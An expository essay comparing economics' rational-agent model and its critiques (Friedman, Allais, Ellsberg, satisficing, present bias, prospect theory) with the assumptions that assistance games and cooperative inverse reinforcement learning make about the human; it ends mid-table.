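# Economics and the rational-agent model: what its history suggests for assistance games

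## The rational person in economics and in assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person whose goals it does not fully know. The machine has to learn those goals as it helps, largely from what the person does. Computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, published the basic version in 2016. Most of the results proved since then concern a person who knows their own goals and pursues them rationally, or nearly so.

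Economists have long used a similar model of a person, often called *homo economicus*, and have spent decades studying how their conclusions change when the model is more like a real person. This work shares a good deal of mathematics with research on assistance games, but few authors have compared the two at length. Results about assistance games bear on how much control people could keep over capable machines, so it matters whether those results hold for people who are not ideally rational.

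### The rational-agent model

The rational-agent model assumes that a person has stable, consistent preferences and always picks the best available option given their beliefs. Wim Naudé's *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023) sets out the textbook version. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water also prefers coffee to water. Continuity requires that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The usual statement also includes independence, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.

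In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions behaves as if they were maximising expected utility. For a gamble that yields outcome x_i with probability p_i, that quantity is

EU = Σ p_i · U(x_i)

where U scores each outcome by how much the person values it. Utility is not the same thing as money, as an old puzzle shows. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays 2^n dollars if that happens on toss n. Each possible n adds (1/2)^n × 2^n = 1 dollar to the average payout, so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli's answer, in 1738, was that people weigh the utility of the winnings and not the winnings themselves.

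The model also assumes that, where there are no objective odds, the person holds subjective probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Finally, the person discounts the future at a constant rate, so a reward t periods away counts for gamma^t of its value today, where gamma is between 0 and 1. Someone who discounts this way never reverses a plan merely because the date has come closer.

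The theorem describes people's behaviour, not what goes on in their heads. Economists also usually start from behaviour, inferring what people want from what they choose, a practice they call revealed preference.

AI researchers adopted the same model for their machines. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the field's idea of an intelligent agent to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, among older sources. *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) describes AI researchers as trying to build a "synthetic homo economicus". David Parkes also told Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) that rationality is "a shared construct between AI and economics". Naudé thinks AI systems may resemble *homo economicus* more closely than people do.

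All of these remarks are about the machine. An assistance game also models the person whom the machine serves as *homo economicus*. The assumption is different there, because an engineer can try to make a machine more rational but has to work with the person as they are.

### The assistance game

The assistance game developed directly from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the machine learns behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour was at least roughly optimal.

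Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two faults in using inverse reinforcement learning to build helpful machines. The smaller is that the robot may adopt the person's desires as its own. After learning that someone wants coffee in the morning, it would want coffee too. The larger is that the method treats the person as acting alone. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may explain the steps or show it where the spare coffee is, because making a cup as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach.

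Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a two-player game in which a human and a machine share one reward function. Theta is the part of that function that only the human knows. Play begins with a random draw of theta and the starting state of the world from a prior distribution that both players know. In every round, both players see the current state, choose actions, observe each other's choice and receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_M; theta), where s is the state and a_H and a_M are the actions of the human and the machine. The state then changes and the next round starts.

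A policy is a rule for choosing a player's actions based on everything that player has seen. The solution of the game is the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. It is the best the two could do if they could agree on their policies before the human learned theta.

In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author, gave the example of a helper who sees someone choose tea or coffee and then knows which to make in future. Suppose a household robot initially treats the two drinks as equally likely to be the person's favourite. On Monday the person makes their own drink while the robot watches, and from Tuesday the robot makes it. The reward is 1 for the favourite drink and 0 for the other. Without Monday's observation, the robot would be right half the time. If the person picks their favourite on Monday,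 and the robot assumes that they do, it is right every day after that. This is revealed preference, except that the robot then acts on what it infers.

The 2016 paper makes its own comparison with economics, but with a different part of it, the principal–agent problem. In that problem, an employer, for example, designs incentives for an employee who has desires of their own. The machine in the assistance game has no such desires, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the whole difficulty to what it does not know. This removes the conflict of interest but keeps the assumption that the employer is rational.

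### Noisy rationality

People do not always pick their favourite. If the person reaches for the tea by mistake on Monday, a robot that assumes people always choose what they prefer will serve tea from then on. Russell gives the example of a chess game. The loser made a mistake somewhere, but a machine that took every move as rational might conclude that the loser wanted to lose.

The usual remedy is to treat the person as noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. They choose each option with probability proportional to exp(value / tau):

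P(a) = exp(V(a)/tau) / Σ_b exp(V(b)/tau)

A person with a noise level tau of 0 is perfectly rational, and as tau grows very large, their choices become close to random. In the drinks example with tau = 1, someone who loves coffee chooses it about 73% of the time. The robot that began at even odds should be 73% confident that the person loves coffee after seeing them choose it once, and 88% confident after seeing it twice. With tau = 0.5, it would reach 88% after the first cup. The formula also implies that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, an assumption about people that could be wrong.

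The machine can even do better if it assumes some noise in the human's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task in which the human chose a route partly to inform the machine, and they varied how rational the machine assumed the human to be. The machine did best at an intermediate setting. It learned nothing when it assumed random behaviour, and when it assumed perfect rationality it could not distinguish between the many values of theta that predicted the same route.

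The formula comes from psychology and economics. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived choice probabilities of this kind from a single condition, that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The economist Daniel McFadden drew on Luce, and on earlier work by Louis Thurstone and Jacob Marschak, to predict how people travel. His reasoning, as set out in Access Magazine, started from differences in taste rather than from mistakes. People who face the same fares and timetables choose differently because their tastes differ, and an analyst who cannot see those tastes can only attach probabilities to the choices.

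McFadden tested the method on BART, the rail system under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden has since said that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus.

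Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning later adopted the same formula. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and trace how each explains the randomness. In the economists' version, the person chooses perfectly, but their reward includes a passing taste that the observer cannot see. If these hidden tastes follow a particular bell-like distribution, the formula holds exactly. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which puts probabilities on possible reward functions, treats the randomness as error. In a third version, people randomise on purpose. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, point out that this version leads to the same inferred rewards as the economists' version.

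For a one-off choice such as a drink, all of these readings give the same probabilities, but they differ in what they imply a helper should do. That difference is an inference from the accounts, not a point made in the surveys. Suppose the coffee-lover reaches for tea on Thursday. If the noise is a hidden taste, they want tea that day and the robot should hand it over. If the noise is error, the robot might do better to offer coffee.

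The formula also brings a known defect from economics into assistance games. If someone is indifferent between tea and coffee, the formula gives each a probability of a half. But if the tea comes in either a red mug or a blue one, the formula counts three equally good options, and the probability of coffee falls to a third. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a recent paper on assistance games, avoids a version of it by treating actions with equivalent effects as one action.

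### What the game assumes about the person

Most of what the basic game assumes about its human player has a counterpart in economics.

| In the basic assistance game | In economics |
|---|---|
| The human knows theta | People know their own preferences |
| Theta never changes | Preferences are stable |
| One reward function scores every outcome | Preferences are complete |
| One discount factor covers the whole game | Discounting is constant |
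| The human acts optimally, or with simple noise | People pick the best option, or follow McFadden's formula |
| Both players know the prior | Players in a game with hidden information share a common prior |
| Human and machine follow the best pair of policies | Players reach an equilibrium, and the same one |

Rawat and Rust make the comparison for optimal choice, constant discounting and the noise formula, which both literatures they discuss use. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes it for completeness. In that paper's version of the game, using a single scale of utility amounts to assuming that the human can compare any two options. The other pairings are inferences from the definitions.

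The first two rows are in tension. When Filan asked how realistic it was for the human to observe a fixed theta, Hadfield-Menell replied that it depends on what theta stands for. Theta could be the person's welfare in a philosopher's sense, which may well stay fixed, but then its link to behaviour could be very complicated, and it is doubtful that anyone observes their own theta. Or theta could be how the person feels from day to day. Behaviour tracks those feelings better, but the feelings change.

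Later work relaxes these assumptions one or two at a time. Hadfield-Menell described a version, developed with Lawrence Chan and others, in which the human does not know theta at first and learns it by experience, like a visitor from a society without tea or coffee. The robot would learn very little from watching that person's first choice. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* still assumes that the human knows the objective from the start.

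Coordination is the hardest of the assumptions to defend. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded in 2016 that programming both players to follow an agreed policy is "clearly infeasible in reality". *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption. In its model, the human and the assistant learn separately over many rounds, and theta can change between rounds. The paper proves that the pair can obtain about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight would have obtained, minus a shortfall whose average per round becomes negligible as play continues. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem that most theorists believe are different turn out to be the same.

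This is progress on coordination, but half of the construction is an algorithm for the human. In each round the person is supposed to run a large optimisation over all their past preferences and play the result. They must still be rational enough to learn a plan, though they no longer have to agree on one. The sequence of preferences is also fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can change what the person wants.

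### How literally to take the model

In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as "first and foremost" an analytical tool rather than a description of people. They are a way to write down assumptions about a person and a machine and study what follows. CIRL is the "simplest base case" of the family, while the situation that concerns Hadfield-Menell involves many people, shifting goals and a great deal that nobody observes. Hadfield-Menell said of the assumption that the human sees a fixed theta, "Like all models, it's wrong but perhaps useful." Hadfield-Menell also did not claim that building current AI systems as solutions to assistance games would by itself do much to reduce catastrophic risk.

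Hadfield-Menell advised thinking about equilibria in these games "carefully", and thought they were mainly useful for showing the limits of communication. If even the best pair of policies leaves the machine not knowing part of what the person wants, no actual person and machine can do better in that setting, and they need more interaction before anyone relies on the machine. Used this way, the model of a rational human gives an upper limit on what the pair can achieve, and the limit still holds when human error makes them do worse.

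Other results are assurances about how a machine will behave, such as the finding that a machine unsure of a person's goals has reason to let that person switch it off. These assurances depend on what the machine can learn from the person's choices, and so on how the person chooses. Rawat and Rust observe that a program that beats every human at chess is evidence that people are not perfect optimisers. They also note that there is still relatively little work on inferring rewards from people whose rationality is limited.

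It took economists a long time to learn which of their conclusions about *homo economicus* held for ordinary people and which did not. Assistance games raise the question of how much of what they learned carries over when a machine watches a person's choices and acts on what it infers from them.

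## How economists justified a model they knew to be false

Economists built much of their science on a model of people as rational, while freely admitting that nobody closely fits it. They gave several reasons for thinking that the model's inaccuracy did no harm. A researcher who assumes a rational human in an assistance game also needs a reason for doing so, and some of the economists' reasons suit a market better than a machine that helps one person. None of these economists was writing about assistance games, so applying their arguments to these games is a matter of inference.

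### Mill's wealth-seeker

John Stuart Mill set out an early defence in an 1836 essay, later included in his *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*. He described political economy as the study of a being who always prefers more wealth to less and is held back only by a dislike of work and a desire for expensive pleasures now. He called this an "arbitrary definition of man" and compared it to the geometer's line, which has length but no breadth. He added that no economist had ever been so absurd as to think real people were like this. The purpose was to study one cause at a time, as astronomers had to understand the pull towards the sun and a planet's forward motion separately before combining them to explain its orbit.

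Mill limited the model's conclusions to those parts of life where wealth is the main aim, and said that even there economists have to correct them by making "proper allowance" for other motives. He also regretted that economists did not print their definition of man at the front of their books, where readers would be less likely to forget it. Papers on assistance games do better here, because their proofs require an explicit description of how the human behaves.

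In 1883, the German economist Gustav Schmoller attacked Carl Menger's method with the example of a chemist who studied air by considering only the nitrogen, because there is most of it. Schmoller said the other chemists would throw this one out of the laboratory. Menger thought that testing pure theory against experience was like correcting geometry by measuring real objects. Schlicht (2020), who quotes Schmoller's passage in *The Homo Economicus Under Experimental Attack*, points out that a model defended in Menger's way can be irrelevant but never wrong, and that someone still has to say when the approximation works.

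Economists later relaxed the assumption that a rational person is selfish. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007), in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory*, distinguish "thick" rationality, which means pursuing one's own interest, from "thin" rationality, which means only that choices are consistent. Assistance games need only the thin kind, because theta can include a wish to give away all one's money. Schmoller's complaint about neglected motives is therefore a minor problem for them, but evidence that people's choices are inconsistent is a much more serious one.

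### Friedman's billiard player

In the most famous defence, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman (1953) argued that the only relevant test of a theory is whether its predictions agree with experience. He expected important theories to have "wildly inaccurate" assumptions, because a theory that explains a lot with a little has to leave out nearly everything.

An expert billiard player makes shots as if they could judge every angle by eye and solve the equations of motion instantly. No player does this, yet the assumption should predict the shots very well. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products, and chose the output with the highest expected return. In his view, asking managers how they really set prices is no better a test of this assumption than asking the billiard player how they aim is of the first.

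Friedman did not accept just any assumption. For example, the standard formula for a falling body leaves out the effect of air. It works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather, though the air pressure is the same for both. Theorists have to test a formula to find out where it works, and Friedman counted the list of suitable circumstances as part of the theory.

The billiard example also depends on selection. Players who could not make such shots would not be experts, and Friedman argued that firms which strayed far from the best policy would not stay in business for long. No similar process removes people who choose drinks badly. Some of Friedman's argument can therefore apply to a machine that assists surgeons or chess champions, who have already passed a test of skill, but not to a household robot, whose users have not been selected in this way.

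### The replies

Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, mocked Friedman's position as the "principle of unreality". The phrase comes from remarks for a 1962 symposium, reprinted as Simon (2007), *Testability and Approximation*. Simon preferred a principle of continuity, under which conclusions should come close to the truth if real conditions come close to the assumptions. On this view, unrealistic assumptions are a flaw that theorists tolerate because they cannot calculate with anything better.

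However, a nearly true assumption does not guarantee nearly true conclusions. Suppose someone takes the wrong drink one morning in a hundred, and a robot assumes that they never do. Over a hundred mornings, there is a 63% chance of at least one slip, after which neither "loves tea" nor "loves coffee" fits everything the robot has seen. If the robot allows for even a small chance of error, a slip no longer rules out the correct preference.

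*Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) says that Paul Samuelson, replying in 1963, accused Friedman of reasoning backwards, from true consequences to an acceptable theory. Confirming only a few of a theory's consequences supports, at most, the part of the theory needed to derive them. If that part contains a false assumption, nothing guarantees that the predictions will keep coming true. In *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, Caamaño Alegre (2020) repeats the economist Tony Lawson's example of a theory that predicts correctly but teaches us nothing about bears. From "all polar bears eat snow" and "all snow-eaters are white", it follows that all polar bears are white.

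The philosopher Dan Hausman compared following Friedman's rule to judging a used car only by a test drive. A good car drives well, but a buyer can still learn something by looking under the bonnet, because a test drive covers only a few roads. Likewise, theories are most useful in circumstances where nobody has yet checked their predictions, and there the assumptions are some of the best evidence available. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* applies the point to machine-learning models, which can behave strangely on inputs unlike their training data.

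### Allais, Ellsberg and satisficing

In the same year as Friedman's essay, the French economist Maurice Allais published a problem in which the model's predictions themselves failed. People make two choices, given here in modern money.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

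Many people take A in the first choice and B in the second. No utility function allows this. Let U(1) and U(5) be the utilities of one and five million dollars, and let nothing have a utility of 0. Preferring A in the first choice means that

U(1) > 0.89·U(1) + 0.10·U(5), and so 0.11·U(1) > 0.10·U(5).

Preferring B in the second choice means that 0.10·U(5) > 0.11·U(1), which is the exact opposite.

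The axiom that fails is independence. In both choices, A and B differ in only 11 cases out of 100. In the other 89, both options pay a million dollars in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence requires people to ignore whatever the two options share, and many people do not.

Adding noise does not help. In both choices, the value of A minus the value of B is 0.11·U(1) − 0.10·U(5), so a noisily rational person must choose A equally often in each, whatever tau is. If a machine is given tau and repeatedly observes someone pick A in the first choice and B in the second, its best fit will be that the two options are equally good. It will infer that five million dollars is worth only 10% more to this person than one million, and that they choose at random. In fact their choices are perfectly predictable, and further repetitions would only increase the machine's confidence in this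 wrong estimate.

Leonard Savage, one of the main defenders of the axioms, gave answers that violated them when Allais posed the problem, and later decided that his answers had been an error. A helper that had seen only those first answers would not have known that Savage would reject them.

Daniel Ellsberg found a similar problem with beliefs in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think black less likely than red. Yet they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black more likely. No single set of subjective probabilities fits both choices. Ellsberg's evidence was informal, but later experiments found the same pattern. In an assistance game, this pattern would undermine the assumption that the human starts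 from a definite prior.

Simon had already proposed in 1955 that economists start instead from a person with limited time and knowledge. Such a person cannot compare every option, so they decide what would be good enough, look at options one at a time and take the first that meets that level. For example, someone selling a house sets a price and accepts the first offer that matches it. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are rare. Simon soon named this satisficing. In *What Simon Says*, Heukelom (2007) describes Simon's larger theme as how people organise themselves, in firms for example, to be more rational together than any of them could be alone. A machine that helps people could be seen as another arrangement of that kind.

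Satisficing can badly mislead a robot that expects noisy rationality. Suppose someone prefers coffee but finds tea good enough, and takes tea ten mornings in a row because it is at the front of the cupboard. With the reward of 1 for the favourite drink and a tau of 1, a robot that began at even odds would be more than 99.99% confident that they prefer tea, although their choices show only that tea is acceptable and easy to reach.

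### Three kinds of false assumption

These findings show that the rational-agent model is wrong about people in particular ways, but they do not show when that matters. The philosopher Alan Musgrave offered a way to find out. Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, argued that Friedman had run together three kinds of assumption. As Caamaño Alegre explains, "assume that the budget is balanced" could mean any of them:

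- Whether the budget balances makes no detectable difference to the result. This is a negligibility assumption.
- The theory applies only where the budget balances. This is a domain assumption.
- Suppose for now that the budget balances, so that the first version of the theory is simple. This is a heuristic assumption.

In *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, Mäki uses the assumption that a country has no foreign trade. Taken literally, it is nearly always false, but the claim that foreign trade makes too little difference to matter may well be true. Mäki adds that what is negligible depends on the purpose. In an assistance game, a person's occasional mistakes may be negligible when a robot is making their drinks but serious when it is investing their savings.

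The basic assistance game's assumptions about the human can be sorted in the same way. This sorting is an inference and gives each assumption its most charitable reading.

| Assumption | Kind | What its user has to show or do |
|---|---|---|
| Theta never changes | Negligible, in short tasks | Show that tastes shift too little during the task to affect what the machine should do |
| One discount factor covers the whole game | Negligible, when all rewards arrive close together | Show that impatience would not alter the choice |
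| The human knows theta | Domain-limiting | Keep to tasks where people know what they want |
| One reward function scores every outcome | Domain-limiting | Keep to options that the person can compare |
| The human acts optimally, or with simple noise | Heuristic | Replace it with a better account of how people choose |
| Both players know the prior | Heuristic | Let the two start from different beliefs |
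| Both follow the best pair of policies | Heuristic | Let them learn to work together |

A negligibility assumption can be kept permanently if the evidence supports it, and a domain assumption can be kept if the theory is applied only where the assumption holds. Someone who calls an assumption heuristic can use neither defence, because they accept that it is false, that this affects the result and that the theory is meant to cover cases where it is false. They can defend the simple model only as a step towards a better one. Newton began by treating the planets' pull on one another as negligible. When astronomers' observations improved, the pull could no longer be neglected, and the simple model became a first step towards one that included it. Without that later model, the first would have described only an imaginary solar system.

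Researchers on assistance games have done part of what they promised, since Ananthakrishnan and colleagues no longer assume an agreed pair of policies. The noise formula similarly relaxes the assumption of perfect rationality, but Allais's choices and the tea at the front of the cupboard show that much work remains.

Musgrave also suspected that assumptions change from one kind to another under criticism without anyone noticing. This could happen to the assumption that humans are rational. A researcher might first say that people are close enough to rational for the difference not to matter, then that the theorem covers only rational people, and finally that the assumption is just a starting point. Each position is respectable, but the first supports a claim about machines in ordinary homes, the second supports a claim about machines in very few homes, and the third does not yet support a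 claim about machines in any home.

Not everyone accepts that heuristic assumptions must eventually be dropped. Caamaño Alegre reports Mäki's view that some false assumptions should be kept permanently because they isolate one cause. Johann Heinrich von Thünen's model of farming around a single city, on a plain of uniform soil, isolates the effect of distance on land use, and adding rivers and mountains would make it a worse model. In assistance games, the assumption that the human is rational has at least one permanent use of this sort, which is to calculate the most that any human and machine could achieve together.

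Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, prefers the term "tractability assumptions" for assumptions people make because they cannot otherwise solve the problem. The paper's main example is uncomfortably close to assistance games. In 1957 Robert Solow measured productivity growth as the part of output growth that extra labour and capital did not explain. The calculation required firms' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, which nobody could observe. Solow assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost, and used prices instead. On this measure, American productivity rose in booms and fell in recessions. Robert Hall later dropped the assumption and concluded that it had produced at least part of this pattern, because firms were charging more than marginal cost.

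A machine that infers theta also faces too many unknowns. In the noise formula, choices reveal only the ratio of value to tau. Suppose someone picks coffee over tea 88% of the time in the morning and 73% in the evening. If the machine holds tau fixed at 1, it will infer that coffee's advantage falls from 2 to 1 by evening. But perhaps the person likes coffee just as much in the evening and is tired, so tau has doubled. The inferred change in taste would then be an artefact, like Solow's booms.

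### Critical assumptions

The economist Dani Rodrik proposed a more direct test in the 2015 book *Economics Rules*. An assumption is critical if making it more realistic would substantially change the conclusion. Rodrik's example was the cigarette market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smokers buy 10 − P million packs at a price of P dollars. If competing firms supply P − 2 million packs, smokers buy 4 million packs at $6 each. They buy the same number at the same price if the only seller is a monopolist who makes each pack for $2.

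If the government adds a tax of $1 a pack, both versions still predict the same result: the price rises to $6.50 and sales fall to 3.5 million packs. Assuming competition does no harm here. But if the government caps the price at $4, the competing firms cut their sales to 2 million packs, while the monopolist raises sales to 6 million because holding back supply no longer keeps the price up. The assumption of competition is therefore critical for predicting the effect of the cap.

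Lehtinen and Kuorikoski take a similar position. They think it pointless to attack or defend rationality in the abstract, and ask critics to show that a particular result depends on a false assumption. William Niskanen, for example, modelled government growth by assuming that officials try to maximise their budgets. The model's main result does not follow without that assumption, so anyone who doubts that officials want this has reason to doubt the whole model.

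In the drinks example, one conclusion is that watching the person choose on Monday helps the robot. The critical assumption is that people pick their favourite more often than not, and they need not be perfectly rational. If the person picks their favourite only 73% of the time, a robot that copies Monday's choice has a 73% chance of being right, against 50% for a guess. But if the position of the tea leads most coffee-lovers to take tea, a robot that copies them will do worse than one that guesses.

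### Progressive and degenerating programmes

These tests apply to one model at a time, but the philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted to judge a whole line of research as it changes. In work published in 1970, he observed that scientists protect their central ideas and adjust the assumptions around them when something goes wrong. He called a research programme progressive if the adjustments predict new facts that are then confirmed, and degenerating if they only patch up failures.

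In astronomy, keeping a theory when observations seemed to contradict it has both succeeded and failed. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune close to the predicted place. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's laws, they supposed another planet, called it Vulcan and never found it.

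The same standard applies to repairs of the rational-agent model, including prospect theory, the best-known attempt to account for choices like Allais's. An economist can always explain those choices by adding a dislike of regret to the utility function, but the addition is useful only if it also predicts choices nobody has looked at yet. Likewise, a researcher who adds a new kind of noise to the model of the human in an assistance game whenever it fails to fit the data needs to show that the noise also predicts new choices.

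### Predicting people and helping them

Friedman, too, wanted theories to predict new facts. But he was writing about positive economics, the study of what is, which he kept separate from the question of what ought to be. Mill had drawn a similar line between science, a collection of truths, and art, a set of rules for reaching an end. A machine that helps someone practices an art in Mill's sense, because it uses its model of the person to decide what to do for them.

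Friedman argued that every policy rests on a prediction. In his example, people on both sides of the minimum wage debate mostly agree that workers should earn a living wage. They disagree about whether a legal minimum would achieve this, so better predictions would settle much of the argument. This reasoning works well when people agree on the goal, but in an assistance game the machine is not given the goal.

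The machine also cannot settle the matter by predicting choices well. Friedman conceded that if one hypothesis fits the evidence, infinitely many others do too, and suggested choosing among them for simplicity and fruitfulness. That is often good enough for forecasting, but a helper needs to know whether a coffee-lover's occasional cup of tea is a passing taste or a mistake. A defender of Friedman could demand more predictions, such as whether people are glad of the help a month later. That would be a better test, but it needs a measure of success that does not come from the choices themselves.

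Designing new rules raises a further problem, because a model that predicted people's choices perfectly under the old rules could still fail under the new ones. In the cigarette market, an economist who had seen only the effects of taxes could not tell the two versions apart, and might cap the price expecting the wrong result. Introducing a helpful machine also changes the rules, and people may choose differently once they know that it is watching.

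False assumptions can be legitimate in design. Nurmi, in *F-Twist, Rationality and Political Institutions*, argues that they play a normative role when people use the theory of voting and collective choice to evaluate institutions. Someone drafting a constitution might, for example, assume that officials are selfish as a precaution, without predicting that they will be. Assuming a rational human in an assistance game is usually incautious, because a machine can learn from such a person unusually easily. A designer who was equally careful about a machine's safety would assume that the person makes mistakes.

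## Adding one departure from rationality at a time

A designer who allows for human error has to decide which errors to allow for. Economists faced the same choice after experiments like Allais's showed that people depart from the rational-agent model in regular ways. Their most successful response was to keep the model and add a parameter for each departure. Researchers who infer reward functions from behaviour have since done much the same, sometimes with formulas taken directly from economics. Several of these researchers cite those formulas as their starting point, but the comparison below between the two fields' methods is an inference.

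### Portable extensions

Rabin (2013), in *An Approach to Incorporating Psychology into Economics*, called this method "portable extensions of existing models". The extension adds a parameter to the old model, with one value reproducing that model and another representing the new psychological assumption. The extension is portable if it makes a prediction wherever the old model made one. An economist can then estimate the parameter in one setting, such as gym attendance, and test it in another, such as saving for retirement.

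Matthew Rabin gave a recipe for this in lectures at the Russell Sage Summer Institute in Behavioral Economics (2016). The economist finds a regular and important failure of the current model, adds a parameter to represent it, and works out which value of that parameter reproduces the current model. The new model should need only the information the old one used, and should leave as little as possible to adjust from case to case. Rabin conceded that almost no extension fully achieves this.

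The recipe guards against a fault that Rabin saw in much work on irrationality. Researchers who look only at the old theory's failures can end up with a replacement that explains one anomaly but does worse than the old theory in 79 other situations. A portable extension includes the old theory as the case where its parameter takes one particular value, so researchers can always find that this value fits the data best.

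The noise formula already used in assistance games has the right form, because it contains the rational-agent model as the case where tau is 0 and applies wherever options have values. But it treats all mistakes as random, and many of the best-documented ones are not.

### Present bias

Someone with present bias gives extra weight to the immediate moment. In 1997, Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, represented this by adding one parameter, beta, to constant discounting:

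U = u(today) + beta · [gamma · u(1 day ahead) + gamma² · u(2 days ahead) + …]

If beta is 1, this is the old model. If beta is below 1, everything later than today loses the same fraction of its weight, and the discount rate between later periods is constant. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used the formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about later ones. David Laibson later applied it to a single person at successive times.

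Suppose a task takes 6 units of effort on the day someone does it and brings 8 units of benefit the next day. Let gamma be 1 and beta 0.7. The day before, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the task is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4 and the person plans to do it. On the day itself, the effort is immediate and the task is worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4. The person puts it off, and an observer who assumes rationality infers that they do not want it done.

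As with Allais's choices, allowing for noise does not correct the inference. With a tau of 1, the person would do the task on about 40% of the days they had the chance. A robot that knew the cost and tau but did not model beta would conclude that the benefit was 5.6.

The robot could get the right answer if it also saw decisions made in advance. The evening before, the same person would sign up for the task about 80% of the time. If R is the benefit, the two frequencies tell the robot that

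beta × (R − 6) = 1.4 and beta × R − 6 = −0.4,

and the only solution is a beta of 0.7 and a benefit of 8. This works because the robot already knows the cost, tau and the form of the bias. If something else explained the gap between evening and morning, such as bad news overnight, the same equations would give a precise and wrong answer.

People's beliefs about their own future behaviour also matter. Rabin's lectures suggested, as a rough best guess, that a person might have a beta of 0.7 but expect it to be 0.9 tomorrow. That person thinks the task will be worth −6 + 0.9 × 8 = 1.2 tomorrow, so they put it off today, fully expecting to do it then. The next day they make the same mistake. Someone who correctly expected a beta of 0.7 would know they were going to put it off again, and might pay for a way to commit themselves to doing it.

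Laibson's consumers foresee their own weakness in this way. They can keep savings in an asset they can spend at once or in one that takes a period to sell, and both earn the same return. A person who discounts at a constant rate has no reason to prefer the second, but a present-biased person can use it to avoid spending the money right away. In the model, people's spending follows their income. If the model is right, easier access to credit may have lowered American saving rates by removing this restraint. At the end of 1994, over two thirds of American households' domestic assets were hard to sell quickly. That fits the model, although Laibson acknowledged that people also hold such assets for other reasons, including high returns.

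Lakatos wanted revisions to make predictions like these, which go beyond the broken diets and postponed chores that prompted this one. Testing them takes care, because beta applies to when people feel costs and benefits, which may not be when money changes hands. An employee who keeps putting off pension paperwork gets the money later, which looks like patience if one considers only the payments. Rabin also warned that a common argument, that a rational person could have behaved the same way, is no evidence against a beta of 0.7 unless 0.7 fits the behaviour worse than 1 does.

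### Prospect theory

Prospect theory deals with risk. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, reported that people give too little weight to merely probable outcomes compared with certain ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, extended the theory to gambles with any number of outcomes and removed its implication that people would sometimes choose a plainly inferior gamble.

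The theory changes expected utility in two ways. First, people value gains and losses relative to some reference point, usually what they have now, and not their total wealth. The value of a change x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent makes each extra dollar matter a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for losses to hurt more than equal gains please. Secondly, people replace each probability p with a decision weight. For a gamble with a single prize, the weight is

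w(p) = p^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k]^(1/k),

where k is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If k were 1, the weight would equal the probability. At these lower values, small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little.

The numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts. Four of the gambles show the main pattern. The last column is the value the formulas give with the median parameters.

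| Gamble | Average outcome | Median value to the students | Value from the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 |

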